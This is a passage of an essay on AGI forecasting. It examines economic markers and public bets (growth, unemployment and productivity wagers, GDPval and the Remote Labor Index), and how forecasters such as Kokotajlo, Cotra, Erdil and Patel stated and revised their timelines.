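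GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and slides, where models are strong. Many of the freelance projects involve drawings, video or three-dimensional models, and the agents of 2025 were bad at visually checking their own work. One delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Others produced views of the same house that didn't match. Evaluators rated 46% of the AI work as poor quality, 36% as incomplete and 18% as containing corrupted files. GPT-5 showed a milder form of this weakness on GDPval. More than half of its PDF files had black squares until Patwardhan and colleagues told it to convert the pages to images and check them.

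The freelance index also leaves out some work that suits AI well, such as back-end programming, because evaluators can't easily judge it on a web page. The agents earned less than their success rate suggests. Manus passed 2.5% of the projects, but those were worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%.

By July 2026 the top score had risen more than sixfold. The Center for AI Safety announced the new results in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and The Decoder reported 16.1% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The previous best had been about 4%. Fable 5 still failed about five projects in six, but scores won't stay low for long if they keep doubling from one model to the next.

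Even a perfect score on either test would fall short of Nilsson's standard. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on both to go with real usefulness, but they point out that the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained. In most jobs, someone first has to find out what the client wants, notice that the brief is wrong, or persuade a colleague. GDPval supplies the context in the prompt, and models did worse when the researchers provided less of it. The Remote Labor Index excludes any project that requires a conversation with the client or a team.

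### Ten per cent growth

In a February 2025 interview, which Patel published in full as *Satya Nadella*, Nadella said, "The real benchmark is: the world growing at 10%." He had just said that if AI is like the Industrial Revolution, it should bring that kind of growth.

At 10% a year the world economy would double in a little over seven years. A moment earlier Nadella had given looser figures, "10%, 7%", and 5% after inflation for the developed world. He also said that rich countries' growth of about 2% was zero after inflation, though economists usually quote that figure after inflation. So it is unclear whether his 10% marker includes inflation. The marker also has no date, so slow growth could never show that AI had failed to meet it.

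In August 2026 Benjamin Moll, an economist at the London School of Economics, and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen in a bet on economic growth. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US output per person after inflation is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. At 2% a year, that much growth takes about seven years. Because growth is measured from the previous peak, a rebound from a deep recession won't count. Only humans count as persons, in case official statistics ever include AI systems in the population. The two sides will settle the bet using the government's published series, with a neutral arbiter if that series ends or they disagree.

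MacAskill's side breaks even if it has a 20% chance of winning. An economist who has called a bet "a tax on bullshit" wrote in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) that neither side was guilty of bullshit and that he would side with Moll.

The threshold is so high that MacAskill's side could lose even if AI transformed the world. If output per person grew by 14% a year from 2028 to 2033, it would more than double in six years, but no year would reach 15%. A win would be very strong evidence of general AI, since no ordinary technology has made a rich country grow that fast, while a loss would be much weaker evidence against it.

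### Twenty per cent unemployment

Amodei warned in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (28 May 2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, a window that ends in May 2030. In one scenario he described, cancer is cured, the economy grows at 10% a year, and a fifth of people have no job, which would meet both Nadella's marker and Amodei's.

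Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued in July 2026 that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. That doesn't contradict Amodei's warning, which he had repeated in January and which had nearly four years left to run. The warning would be hard to contradict anyway, since he said only that AI "could" cause such a rise. He didn't state a probability, which would have turned the warning into a forecast.

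People have bet on smaller rises. In *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$ that the unemployment rate*, Grilo bet that US unemployment in 2027 will be below 8%. One commenter, Thomas Kwa, agreed with Grilo for a reason unrelated to doubts about AI. He argued that unemployment would rise that far only if displaced people couldn't find other work, even in an economy that AI is helping to grow, and that robots won't be ready to take the physical jobs by then.

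The same reasoning applies after 2027. Even if machines are better than people at everything, people can stay employed in the work where their disadvantage is smallest, perhaps for lower pay. Clark (2026) asks in *Import AI 464* whether AI's abilities will expand faster than people's comparative advantage. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that they will. People who lost their jobs to electronic calculators could learn work that a calculator couldn't do, but an AI with general skills might learn the new work too.

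If AI lowered people's pay without putting them out of work, the effect would appear in workers' share of national income before it appeared in the unemployment rate. The US share has drifted down since about 2000, long before LLMs existed, so a slow decline isn't evidence of general AI. If machines could do most jobs, the share would presumably fall much faster.

### The bet on productivity

Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, expects AI to bring a boom in productivity, the amount people produce per hour of work. Robert Gordon of Northwestern University thinks the great inventions that raised it are behind us. On the Long Bets site, Brynjolfsson has bet Gordon that US private nonfarm productivity growth "will average over 1.8 percent per year" from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029, as quoted in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*.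 The stakes are only $400, according to Marketplace (2025), so the two men are mainly risking their reputations.

Productivity grew by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s (Syverson 2026), a rate at which Gordon would win the bet. It rose 2.7% in 2024. If growth from early 2020 to the end of 2023 matched the 2010s, the average from the start of the bet to the end of 2024 would be about 1.75%, just short of the threshold. Brynjolfsson would then win if productivity grew by more than about 1.85% a year over the remaining five years. This estimate is least certain for the early years, because the pandemic raised average output per hour when millions of low-paid people lost their jobs, then lowered it when they returned to work.

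A friend of Brynjolfsson's quoted the wager in an article and wrote that Brynjolfsson was not yet claiming victory. Forecasters on the Metaculus question *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year* gave him a 66% chance of winning.

The bet is a good test of Gordon's pessimism but a poor test of scaling. Syverson names the combustion engine, electricity and the computer as earlier technologies that sped up productivity growth, and none of them was intelligent. LLMs that only helped people write emails and code might well lift growth from 1.5% to 2%, so that increase would do little to show whether scaling had produced AGI or just a useful office tool.

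### What a flat economy can hide

The main objection to all of these economic tests is that statistics can lag far behind what a technology can do. *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2019) discussed the clash between astonishing demonstrations and disappointing figures before GPT-3 existed. Patwardhan and colleagues test AI's work directly because of this lag, noting that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy. Nadella also expects a delay. He told Patel that changing how firms work would be a real challenge, and recalled that before PCs a company like Microsoft made its forecasts by passing round faxes and memos, a practice that had to end before spreadsheets saved much time.

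Bottlenecks can also limit the gain after everyone has adopted the technology. Suppose that writing code is 36% of the work behind a software release, that AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, and that planning, reviewing and testing take as long as before. The rate of releases then rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{0.64 + 0.36/2.8} \approx 1.3,$$

which is 30% more releases. If AI wrote the code instantly, releases would still rise by only 56%.

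Caplan makes the broadest version of this argument in *Explosive Growth Bet*, listing bottlenecks in resources, distribution, technology and politics. He thinks the political ones are the worst, because nobody can build quickly in a country where permits take a decade. He bet $2,000 against Barnett's $500 that world output will not exceed its previous yearly peak by 30% in any year before 2043. His argument overstates what Barnett needs to win, since he asks how output could "more than double in a year" when a 30% rise would be enough.

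Slow growth is therefore weaker evidence against AI if these obstacles are large. Two people who took Caplan's question seriously gave very different answers in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*. Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65% once AI automates the vast majority of human tasks. The economist Matt Clancy put it at 10% to 20%. Suppose each began with a 50% belief that such an AI was already at work, and then saw years of ordinary growth. By Bayes' rule, Besiroglu's belief should fall to 26%, while Clancy's should fall only to 46%, using the middle of his range.

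Believers in scaling can't treat every bottleneck as an excuse, though. A general AI would not shorten the queue for a building permit, but it would review code, test it and decide what to build. Those steps need no permit or factory, so if they still hold up software releases once AI has sped up the coding, then either AI can't yet do them well enough or people don't trust it to. The same goes for slow adoption. Firms take on new people every month without reorganizing, and a machine that could learn a job as a new employee does should fit in about as easily. Slow adoption is what we'd expect of a powerful tool that people have to learn to use, so it is some evidence against the claim that AI is already general, but rather little against the claim that more scale will make it so.

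### What proponents would accept as failure

Few supporters of scaling have named an economic result that would show they were wrong. Most of the dated markers come from bets, and the sceptics proposed several of them. In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer, a critic of AI hype, offered Scott Alexander a bet that the economy would stay "normal" until 14 February 2029. According to zeshen, who listed the terms on LessWrong, deBoer would need every one of his conditions to hold. They included:

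- unemployment no higher than 18%
- no official occupational category losing half its jobs
- total output between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level, after inflation
- productivity growth of no more than 8% in any one year.

Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, gave deBoer about a 60% chance of winning and thought the economy would breach many or all of his limits within six to eight years. Traders on Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* put his chances at 61%. Kling also noted that deBoer could lose the whole bet if a tiny occupation lost half its jobs. DeBoer set such wide limits to avoid losing because of a disaster unrelated to AI, and he pointed out that the pandemic had taken unemployment to 15%. Unemployment could therefore reach 17% in 2029, well inside Amodei's range, without deBoer losing.

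| Marker | What would have to happen | Deadline | Break-even probability for those expecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadella | World growth of 10% | None | No bet |
| Amodei | US unemployment of 10–20% | May 2030 | No bet |
| Brynjolfsson–Gordon | US productivity growth averaging over 1.8% a year | End of 2029 | Mainly reputation at stake |
| MacAskill and others–Moll and Ho | US output per person 15% above its previous peak | End of 2033 | 20% |
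| Barnett–Caplan | World output 30% above its previous yearly peak | End of 2042 | 20% |
| Karnofsky–Caplan | World output at least four times, or at most half, its 2024 level | End of 2044 | 17% |

The dates get later as the thresholds get higher, and the latest are too far off to help much in deciding what to believe now. Karnofsky's fourfold rise needs average growth of only about 7% a year for twenty years, so it could happen without growth reaching Barnett's 30% in any year. He also wins if a catastrophe halves world output. None of the people on the fast-growth side has said that losing would show scaling to be wrong, and a low break-even probability gives them no reason to. Someone who thought the chance of explosive growth was 25% would take MacAskill's side even though they would probably lose.

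A fairer test would set separate deadlines for AI's capabilities and its economic effects, and start with work where the obstacles to adoption are smallest. A client can buy a logo or a floor plan from an AI without reorganising a company or asking a regulator. Mazeika and colleagues already calculate "autoflation", the percentage by which the cost of their 240 projects falls if buyers use AI wherever it does an acceptable job more cheaply. Supporters of scaling could name a year by which autoflation will pass 50% on new projects that no model has trained on. If AI still couldn't do the work by then, slow adoption would not explain the failure.

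They could then name a date two or three years later by which the prices real clients pay for such work should have fallen sharply. Prices would be a better measure than total spending, because people may order more animations if they are cheaper. If AI met the first deadline but prices had not fallen sharply by the second, either the evaluators had accepted work that paying clients would reject, or adoption is slow even where almost nothing stands in its way. In either case, people who expect AGI to bring 15% growth within a few years would have to lower their forecasts.

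## What believers in short timelines said would change their minds

People with short timelines, who think AGI will probably arrive within a few years, seldom say what would change their minds. Most of those who do argue that AI has improved because companies have multiplied the computing power and the number of researchers behind it, and that neither can keep growing at the present rate for much longer. If that growth slows before AGI arrives, they lose their main reason for expecting AGI soon.

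Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of *Situational Awareness*, is best known for its forecast of AGI by 2027. By AGI he meant AI that could do everything an AI researcher does. In an addendum, he wrote that if the current scale-up didn't produce AGI "in the next 5-10 years, it might be a long way out". He would therefore begin to doubt short timelines between 2029 and 2034.

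### Why the chance should fall after 2030

Aschenbrenner once thought it arbitrary to put so much probability on AGI arriving in a single decade. He changed his mind when, instead of spreading his uncertainty over years, he spread it over effective computing power, which is computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. He estimated that it would grow about 100,000-fold in four years and more than ten-billion-fold over the decade. Moore's law, the older trend in computer chips, gave 10- to 30-fold growth per decade at its best. If nobody knows how much AGI needs, the decade in which effective computing power grows by the largest factor is the most likely to reach that amount.

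He thinks most of this growth comes from gains that companies can make only once. The cost of a leading model's computing cluster may rise to $100 billion or even $1 trillion by 2030, but after that it can grow only about as fast as the economy. At 2% a year, another tenfold increase would take about 116 years. Chip designers have already moved from general-purpose processors to chips specialised for AI, and will soon have little left to specialise. Most of the best young scientists and engineers will already be working on AI, so the laboratories can't keep multiplying their research staff.

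Suppose Clara gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving in each year from 2027 to 2030, if it hasn't arrived already, and 3% in each year after that. David gives it 15% in every year from 2027 on.

| | Chance of AGI by the end of 2030 | Median date, seen from the end of 2026 | Median date if 2030 ends without AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 48% | 2032 | 2053 |
| David | 48% | 2031 | 2035 |

In 2026, Clara and David would have given the same answer if asked when they expect AGI. But if 2030 ends without it, Clara's median wait becomes about 23 more years, which would refute her short timeline. David's median wait stays at a little over four years no matter how long AGI is delayed.

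Clara's numbers are invented, but they fit Aschenbrenner's estimates fairly well. On his figures, effective computing power grows tenfold about every ten months, so a 15% yearly chance is about 12% for each tenfold increase. If the chance per tenfold increase stays the same, a 3% yearly chance means computing power grows tenfold about 2.3 times a decade, which is still faster than Moore's law at its best.

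Benjamin Todd reaches a similar conclusion in 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (March 2025, updated October 2026). AI chips already take up about half of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker. Once they take up nearly all of it, growth will depend on new factories and on lithography machines that only ASML makes. Todd thinks chip output might then grow by 20% a year, with each year's chips perhaps 30% better. Computing power for training would grow by about 50% a year, compared with three- to fivefold a year recently. Research staff will also be hard to keep multiplying, since OpenAI alone grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in 2025. If growth in computing power and staff both slows sharply, progress that used to take two years might take five to seven.

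Todd expects the "moment of truth" between 2028 and 2032. If AI can't contribute to AI research by then, he says, the yearly chance of reaching that point falls substantially. But his rough probabilities imply a much gentler decline. He gives 40% to a fast scenario in the next few years, 30% to a slower one before 2036, and 30% to everything else. If the fast scenario means 2027 to 2029, the yearly chance is about 15% in that period and about 11% from 2030 through 2035. So if transformative AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2029, Todd should still give it a 50% chance of arriving before 2036. He adds that the figures can easily move by 25 percentage points "depending on the day", a larger shift than most evidence would cause.

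He has also reported that one of his own forecasts was too low. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI had saturated the benchmark by September 2026.

Todd also allows that the slowdown might come later, because if AI were earning trillions of dollars a year, companies could afford many more power stations and chip factories. That is a fair point, but it means believers should base their test on computing power rather than dates. They should say how much more could be used without producing AGI before they would change their minds.

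### What Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil said in 2023

Daniel Kokotajlo has named something that would change his mind. *AI Timelines*, by Habryka, Cotra and colleagues, records a written debate between Kokotajlo (then at OpenAI), Ajeya Cotra (of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy) and Ege Erdil (of the research group Epoch). Each gave a median estimate of how long it would take until AI could do 99% of the jobs then done entirely remotely. Kokotajlo said four years, Cotra 13 and Erdil 40.

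In the comments on *AI Timelines*, a reader asked whether forecasters who turned out to be wrong would blame their models or say that governments had held AI back. Kokotajlo said people could tell from the largest training run of 2030. If it used about as much computing power as the largest in 2023, he said, governments must have intervened. If it used hundreds or thousands of times more, and the systems were of the same type, "then I'll very happily say I was wrong".

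Kokotajlo's condition for changing his mind seems to be the best that any believer in short timelines has offered. He said in advance how anyone could check whether the conditions of his forecast were met, which guards against one of the excuses Tetlock catalogued, that they never were. The check will probably apply, because Todd expects a run with about 1,000 times GPT-4's computing power to be possible around 2028. But Kokotajlo didn't say how far he would move his date, and people could dispute whether a reasoning model with a large harness is the same type of system as GPT-4.

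Kokotajlo accepted a nearer deadline in the same thread. A commenter argued that LLMs couldn't handle projects that take a person a week because they lacked long-term memory and the ability to explore a problem by trial and error. Kokotajlo agreed that AGI needed both, and said that if nobody had made significant progress on them within four years, he would admit he had been "totally wrong about something". That condition is very unlikely to be met. According to Todd, by September 2026 the best agents succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take an expert more than 16 hours.

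Over dinner, Kokotajlo and Erdil found a test on which their predictions differed. Kokotajlo, a philosopher who doesn't write code, had ideas for AI safety experiments that he couldn't carry out without engineers. He thought AI assistants would probably be able to replace the engineers within four years, writing and debugging the code while he designed the experiments and interpreted the results. Erdil thought this would probably not happen within 15 years. If it happened by the four-year deadline, in late 2027, Erdil would move towards Kokotajlo's view, and otherwise Kokotajlo would move towards Erdil's. Kokotajlo is in a good position to judge, since he will know whether his experiments ran, but neither man said how far he would move.

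Erdil also said he would "probably update substantially" towards Kokotajlo if, in 2025, he saw an AI trained on platform games and point-and-click adventures become decent at a first-person shooter after about an hour of play. The AI would never have seen that kind of game before, so the result would be evidence that it could transfer skill to unfamiliar tasks. The absence of such transfer was one of his main reasons for expecting AI to change the economy slowly.

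Cotra also doubted that strong transfer would come soon, but she thought AI could speed up AI research without it. Developers could train a system directly for programming and machine learning, so that it would start out with those skills, as grizzly bears are born with an instinct for catching salmon. Such a system might be worse than a person at learning anything new and still be an excellent AI engineer.

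Kokotajlo then sketched a scenario in six stages and asked everyone for their probability of AGI by 2027 if each stage came true:

| Stage and its date in the scenario | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any stage | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1. A bigger model than GPT-4 that can also use a computer (early 2024) | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| 2. The model becomes a popular general-purpose agent (mid-2024) | 65% | 37% | 12% |
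| 3. A better model plays some new games decently at the first try (early 2025) | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4. Millions treat it as a co-worker, and AI researchers reportedly become twice as productive (mid-2025) | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5. AI does nearly all the research at its own company (early 2026) | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| 6. Superintelligence (mid-2026) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The three agreed about the evidence more than their forecasts suggest. Between the start and stage 4, the odds Kokotajlo gave AGI rose 9-fold, Cotra's 12-fold and Erdil's about 7-fold. Most of their disagreement was in their starting odds. Erdil made his largest jump at stage 5, but an AI that does nearly all the work of an AI company is close to being AGI, so by then there would be little left to predict.

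A few years later Kokotajlo commented that the world had roughly reached stage 4, some months late. According to his own table, he should then have put the probability of AGI by 2027 near 90%. In August 2026 he gave only even odds that AI able to replace the best human researchers would arrive before 2029. The delay explains some of the gap, because it left less time before 2027. One participant had also warned that the stages were too vague to judge whether they had been reached. Still, Kokotajlo had said in advance how the evidence would change his forecast, so he should explain why his forecast didn't change that way.

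### Forecasts with no condition attached

The heads of two leading laboratories have given dates for AGI without saying what would change their minds, or whether a missed date would. Sam Altman said in 2025 that AGI would probably arrive during the current US president's term, which ends in January 2029. In July 2026 he said, "We are, like, in the singularity now." Demis Hassabis said in January 2025 that AGI was "probably 3–5 years away" and in June 2026 that it was "only a few years out".

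Dario Amodei didn't say what would change his mind either. In January 2025 he expected powerful capabilities within two to three years. A year later he said that "if the exponential continues", AI would be better than people at essentially everything within a few years. A slowdown wouldn't prove that forecast wrong, because it would mean only that the exponential hadn't continued. Amodei's company, Anthropic, made a more exact forecast, which Taylor lists. It expected systems in late 2026 or early 2027 that could match Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines and work on their own for days or weeks.

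In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months. Taylor judged the forecast false in the relevant sense as of September 2025 and dismissed the number of lines as an irrelevant measure. Amodei hadn't said whose code counted or how to measure AI's share of it. Lines of code would have been the easiest measure to check, but also the easiest to satisfy, since a developer can have AI produce any amount of routine code. As with his warning about unemployment, he gave no probability, so nobody can say how much confidence he should have lost.

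Software did change quickly afterwards. According to Todd, Anthropic's staff surveys suggest that the speed-up its programmers get from AI rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. Amodei could fairly say that only the timing was off, but only the timing set his six-month forecast apart from the views of many sceptics, who also expected AI to write most code eventually.

Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any one person by the end of 2025 also failed. He has since moved the date to the end of 2026 and then to the end of 2027, each time placing the event within about two years. This fits David's pattern, in which the predicted wait never gets shorter and no miss counts against the view. Musk didn't say what a miss would mean, and he never accepted the bets Gary Marcus offered him.

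### Cotra's ten forecasts for 2026

In January 2026, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra scored the forecasts for 2025 that she had registered in December 2024. She had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, on which OpenAI's o3 jumped from about 2% to about 24% a week after she registered her forecast. She underestimated how much AI companies would be earning by December 2025, forecasting about $17 billion a year when the figure was about $30.5 billion.

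In the same post she made ten forecasts for the end of 2026. In each of five areas she named a task that AI had about an 80% chance of managing by then, and a harder one with about a 20% chance. She scored them on 13 August, in Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models:

| Area | Task at 80% | In August | Task at 20% | In August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Pokémon, or a similar game, as well as a typical ten-year-old | Met | *Slay the Spire 2*, as well as a top player with 50 hours' practice | Not met |
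| Logistics | Organise a child's party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Clearly not met |
| Video | A four-minute film with a fairly coherent plot | Close | A film of over ten minutes that could pass at a festival | Not met, but possible by December |
| Designing games | A simple visual novel with two hours of play | Probably met | A text adventure or visual novel as good as her favourites | Not met |
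| Mathematics | The hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Met | A paper fit for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous, but "beaten in spirit" |

By her probabilities, she should have expected AI to succeed at five of the ten tasks by the end of the year, or about three by mid-August if the successes came at an even pace. By then it had succeeded at three, or four with the mathematics paper, so it was either on her schedule or about a third ahead. That is roughly consistent with her own verdict that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. With only ten tasks, the result depends on whether the mathematics paper counts. She had mostly been thinking about the mathematics itself, but several people told her that AI couldn't yet explain its results well enough to write the paper.

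Cotra's two AI assistants disagreed about whether an AI had already organised a child's party. Anthropic's Fable thought one probably had, without anyone documenting it. OpenAI's Sol thought not, and Cotra leaned towards Sol. The party test grew out of an earlier forecast she had got wrong. When she reviewed the 2023 debate in early 2025, she recalled expecting an assistant that could book flights and restaurants well enough for her to use it, but none had appeared. Meanwhile, AI was improving at programming tasks almost twice as fast as she had expected. She reasoned that if assistants would have been evidence for short timelines, their absence was "at least some evidence for longer timelines". She shortened her timelines, but said they would have matched Kokotajlo's if such assistants had arrived as well.

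That is a good way to treat a mixed record, because she let the miss and the surprise move her views in opposite directions. She was less definite in August 2026. In January she had also given a 10% chance that AI would nearly fully automate AI research by the end of the year, and a 5% chance that it would beat the top human expert in every field. She didn't think the early successes should mechanically raise those figures, because she had picked her ten tasks partly for being easy to specify, and such tasks are disproportionately easy for AI. This is a sound reason, but it was just as true in January. Christiano had said before the Olympiad results how far a gold medal would change his larger beliefs. Cotra gave no such figure for her ten tasks, so readers can see that she was too cautious about mathematics but not what she concludes from that.

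### The AI Futures Project changes its date, and changes it back

Kokotajlo now forecasts with the AI Futures Project. In April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described in detail a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Many readers took this to mean that the authors expected AGI by the end of that year. In November 2025 they added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The two can differ a good deal. Clara's most likely year for AGI is also 2027, at 15%, but her median is 2032. If 2027 ends without AGI, that will therefore count much less against the original forecast than its title suggests.

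The dates then moved four times. The milestones also changed slightly, from AI that can do all of a company's programming to AI that can replace its researchers, so the rows are only roughly comparable:

| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI better than the best programmers in about 2028 (rough median) |
| December 2025 | Automated programming in late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median); Lifland's median settings gave May 2031 |
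| April 2026 | Automated programming in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo); Lifland's date moved by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier again; Kokotajlo gave even odds of AI that can replace the best researchers before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All of them thought such AI likely in 2027 |

The longer timelines came with a new forecasting model, which assumed that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the programming. Evidence from 2025 also pointed to later dates. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the story's numbers with what had happened and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, AI's takeover of research, which the story spreads over 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In July they revised the pace to about 75%, which by the same calculation gives August 2027 to December 2028.

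This kind of grading is possible only because the authors filled the story with numbers. It also goes beyond calling the forecast right or wrong, since they can use a pace of 65% to work out how far to move the date. The drawback is that a believer can respond to any slower pace by moving the date later, and never ask whether the story is wrong about more than timing.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the forecasts shortened in the spring. In early March, Cotra had also found that her forecast for the length of tasks agents could handle was clearly too low.

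In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed what they were measuring. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they admitted that their main measure, the length of programming task that AI can complete, had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what length would amount to replacing programmers, or whether any finite length would, and people disagree about how sharply the trend will bend upwards. They preferred coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Their method extrapolates the uplift minus one, which is zero when AI gives no help. Todd reports that they put the uplift at about 2 and expected it to reach 20 in 2028 if the trend continued. The uplift minus one would then grow from 1 to 19, a little over four doublings, which takes about two years at six months per doubling.

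Three months later METR, an independent evaluation organisation, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up the company's progress about 1.7 times, which put reality five months ahead of the story in *AI 2027*. They had not expected this so soon, and they moved their dates within days.

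This revision did rest on a kind of evidence named in advance. The 2025 story included a figure for how much AI would be speeding up research at each point, and in August the forecasters had said they most wanted to measure that kind of speed-up. The measurement also came from outside the group, but it was imprecise. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. The same calculation applied to those limits puts AI's contribution between about 1.2 and 2.4 times, and 1.2 would have been much less surprising. The estimate covers one company, and the 80% is a guess.

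Lifland and colleagues nevertheless revised their forecasts substantially in response to METR's estimate. Suppose it had led one of them to raise the chance of research-replacing AI by the end of 2027 from 30% to 60%. By Bayes' rule, the estimate would have to be 3.5 times as likely if such AI was coming by then as if it wasn't. That is defensible if a 1.7-fold speed-up very rarely happens long before full automation. Nobody has data on how often it does, because no company has yet automated its research.

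### Two people between the camps

Dwarkesh Patel has interviewed most of the people in this debate and was for some time a moderate sceptic. According to the notes to the Limitless Podcast, he gave AGI a 60% chance by 2040. His main reason for doubt was that models lacked continual learning, the ability to get better at a job from feedback and experience, as a new employee does over months. Current models don't change between conversations unless a developer retrains them. He also gave a practical test, an AI that could do his company's taxes from start to finish, with a median date of 2028. It would have to chase receipts, email people for missing invoices and file the forms as well as a competent manager could in a week.

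On 13 November 2026, Patel (2026) announced in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he had changed his mind. Earlier that year, he would have put superintelligence "at least the better part of a decade" away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and to at least match the best experts in every field by 2030. His reasons were the speed of progress in fields where a program can check the answer, what that progress implies for AI research, and METR's finding about Anthropic.

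None of these is evidence that models have learned to learn on the job. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, published eleven days later, Patel (2026) still maintained that models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits how useful they are. He also rejected the idea that GPT-6 could already automate all office work. He changed his mind because he now thinks that AI can automate AI research without the missing ability he had named, and that the automated researchers will then make so much progress in a single year that AI overtakes people in every other field.

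Cotra made the first half of this argument in 2023 with her grizzly bears. Patel's reversal is honest and he explained it at length, but it shows a limit of naming evidence in advance. He had correctly said that AI lacked continual learning, and then concluded that AI could reach general intelligence without it. Anyone who relied on continual learning as the signal would have missed the change. His tax test remains useful because it doesn't depend on how the AI acquires the skill.

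In 2023, Erdil's median for AI that could do nearly all remote work was in the 2060s. In 2025 he cut his estimate for fully automating such work from 40 years away to 30. By November 2026 his median for full automation was 2040, according to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. That is about 25 years earlier than his 2023 median.

Part of Erdil's shift can be checked against predictions he had written down. In the 2023 debate he described a typical future in which AI might win an Olympiad gold medal in five years, and a single laboratory might earn about $30 billion a year in ten. The medal came in less than two years. By late 2026 Todd put the leading AI companies' combined yearly revenue at about $100 billion, so the largest of them has very probably passed Erdil's figure seven years early. Erdil said in 2025 that revenue had impressed him most. He moved his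 median by only ten years because AI was still improving at long tasks and planning at about the rate he had expected.

His transfer test is harder to settle. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra played ARC's unfamiliar games with fewer actions than the human baseline on most levels, which is close to what he had asked for. But those games are small, and OpenAI hasn't said how many similar ones Astra trained on. It would be much stronger evidence if a system that had never seen a first-person shooter learned to play one in an hour.

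In the November debate, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 through an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration as AI improves itself. Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Moving from 20% to 50% multiplies the odds by four, which is about the strength Kokotajlo had assigned to stage 4 of his scenario as evidence. One more piece of evidence that strong could bring their estimates level.

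For 2027, Kokotajlo predicts superintelligence, while Erdil predicts AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Erdil once said that AI learning to beat each game from scratch would move him substantially towards Kokotajlo. If he expects that by 2027, he ought to have moved already. If he instead expects developers to train the AI on thousands of games, his prediction is consistent with a median of 2040. Someone could test whether the system learns from scratch by giving it games released after its training ended and counting the hours it needs to beat them.
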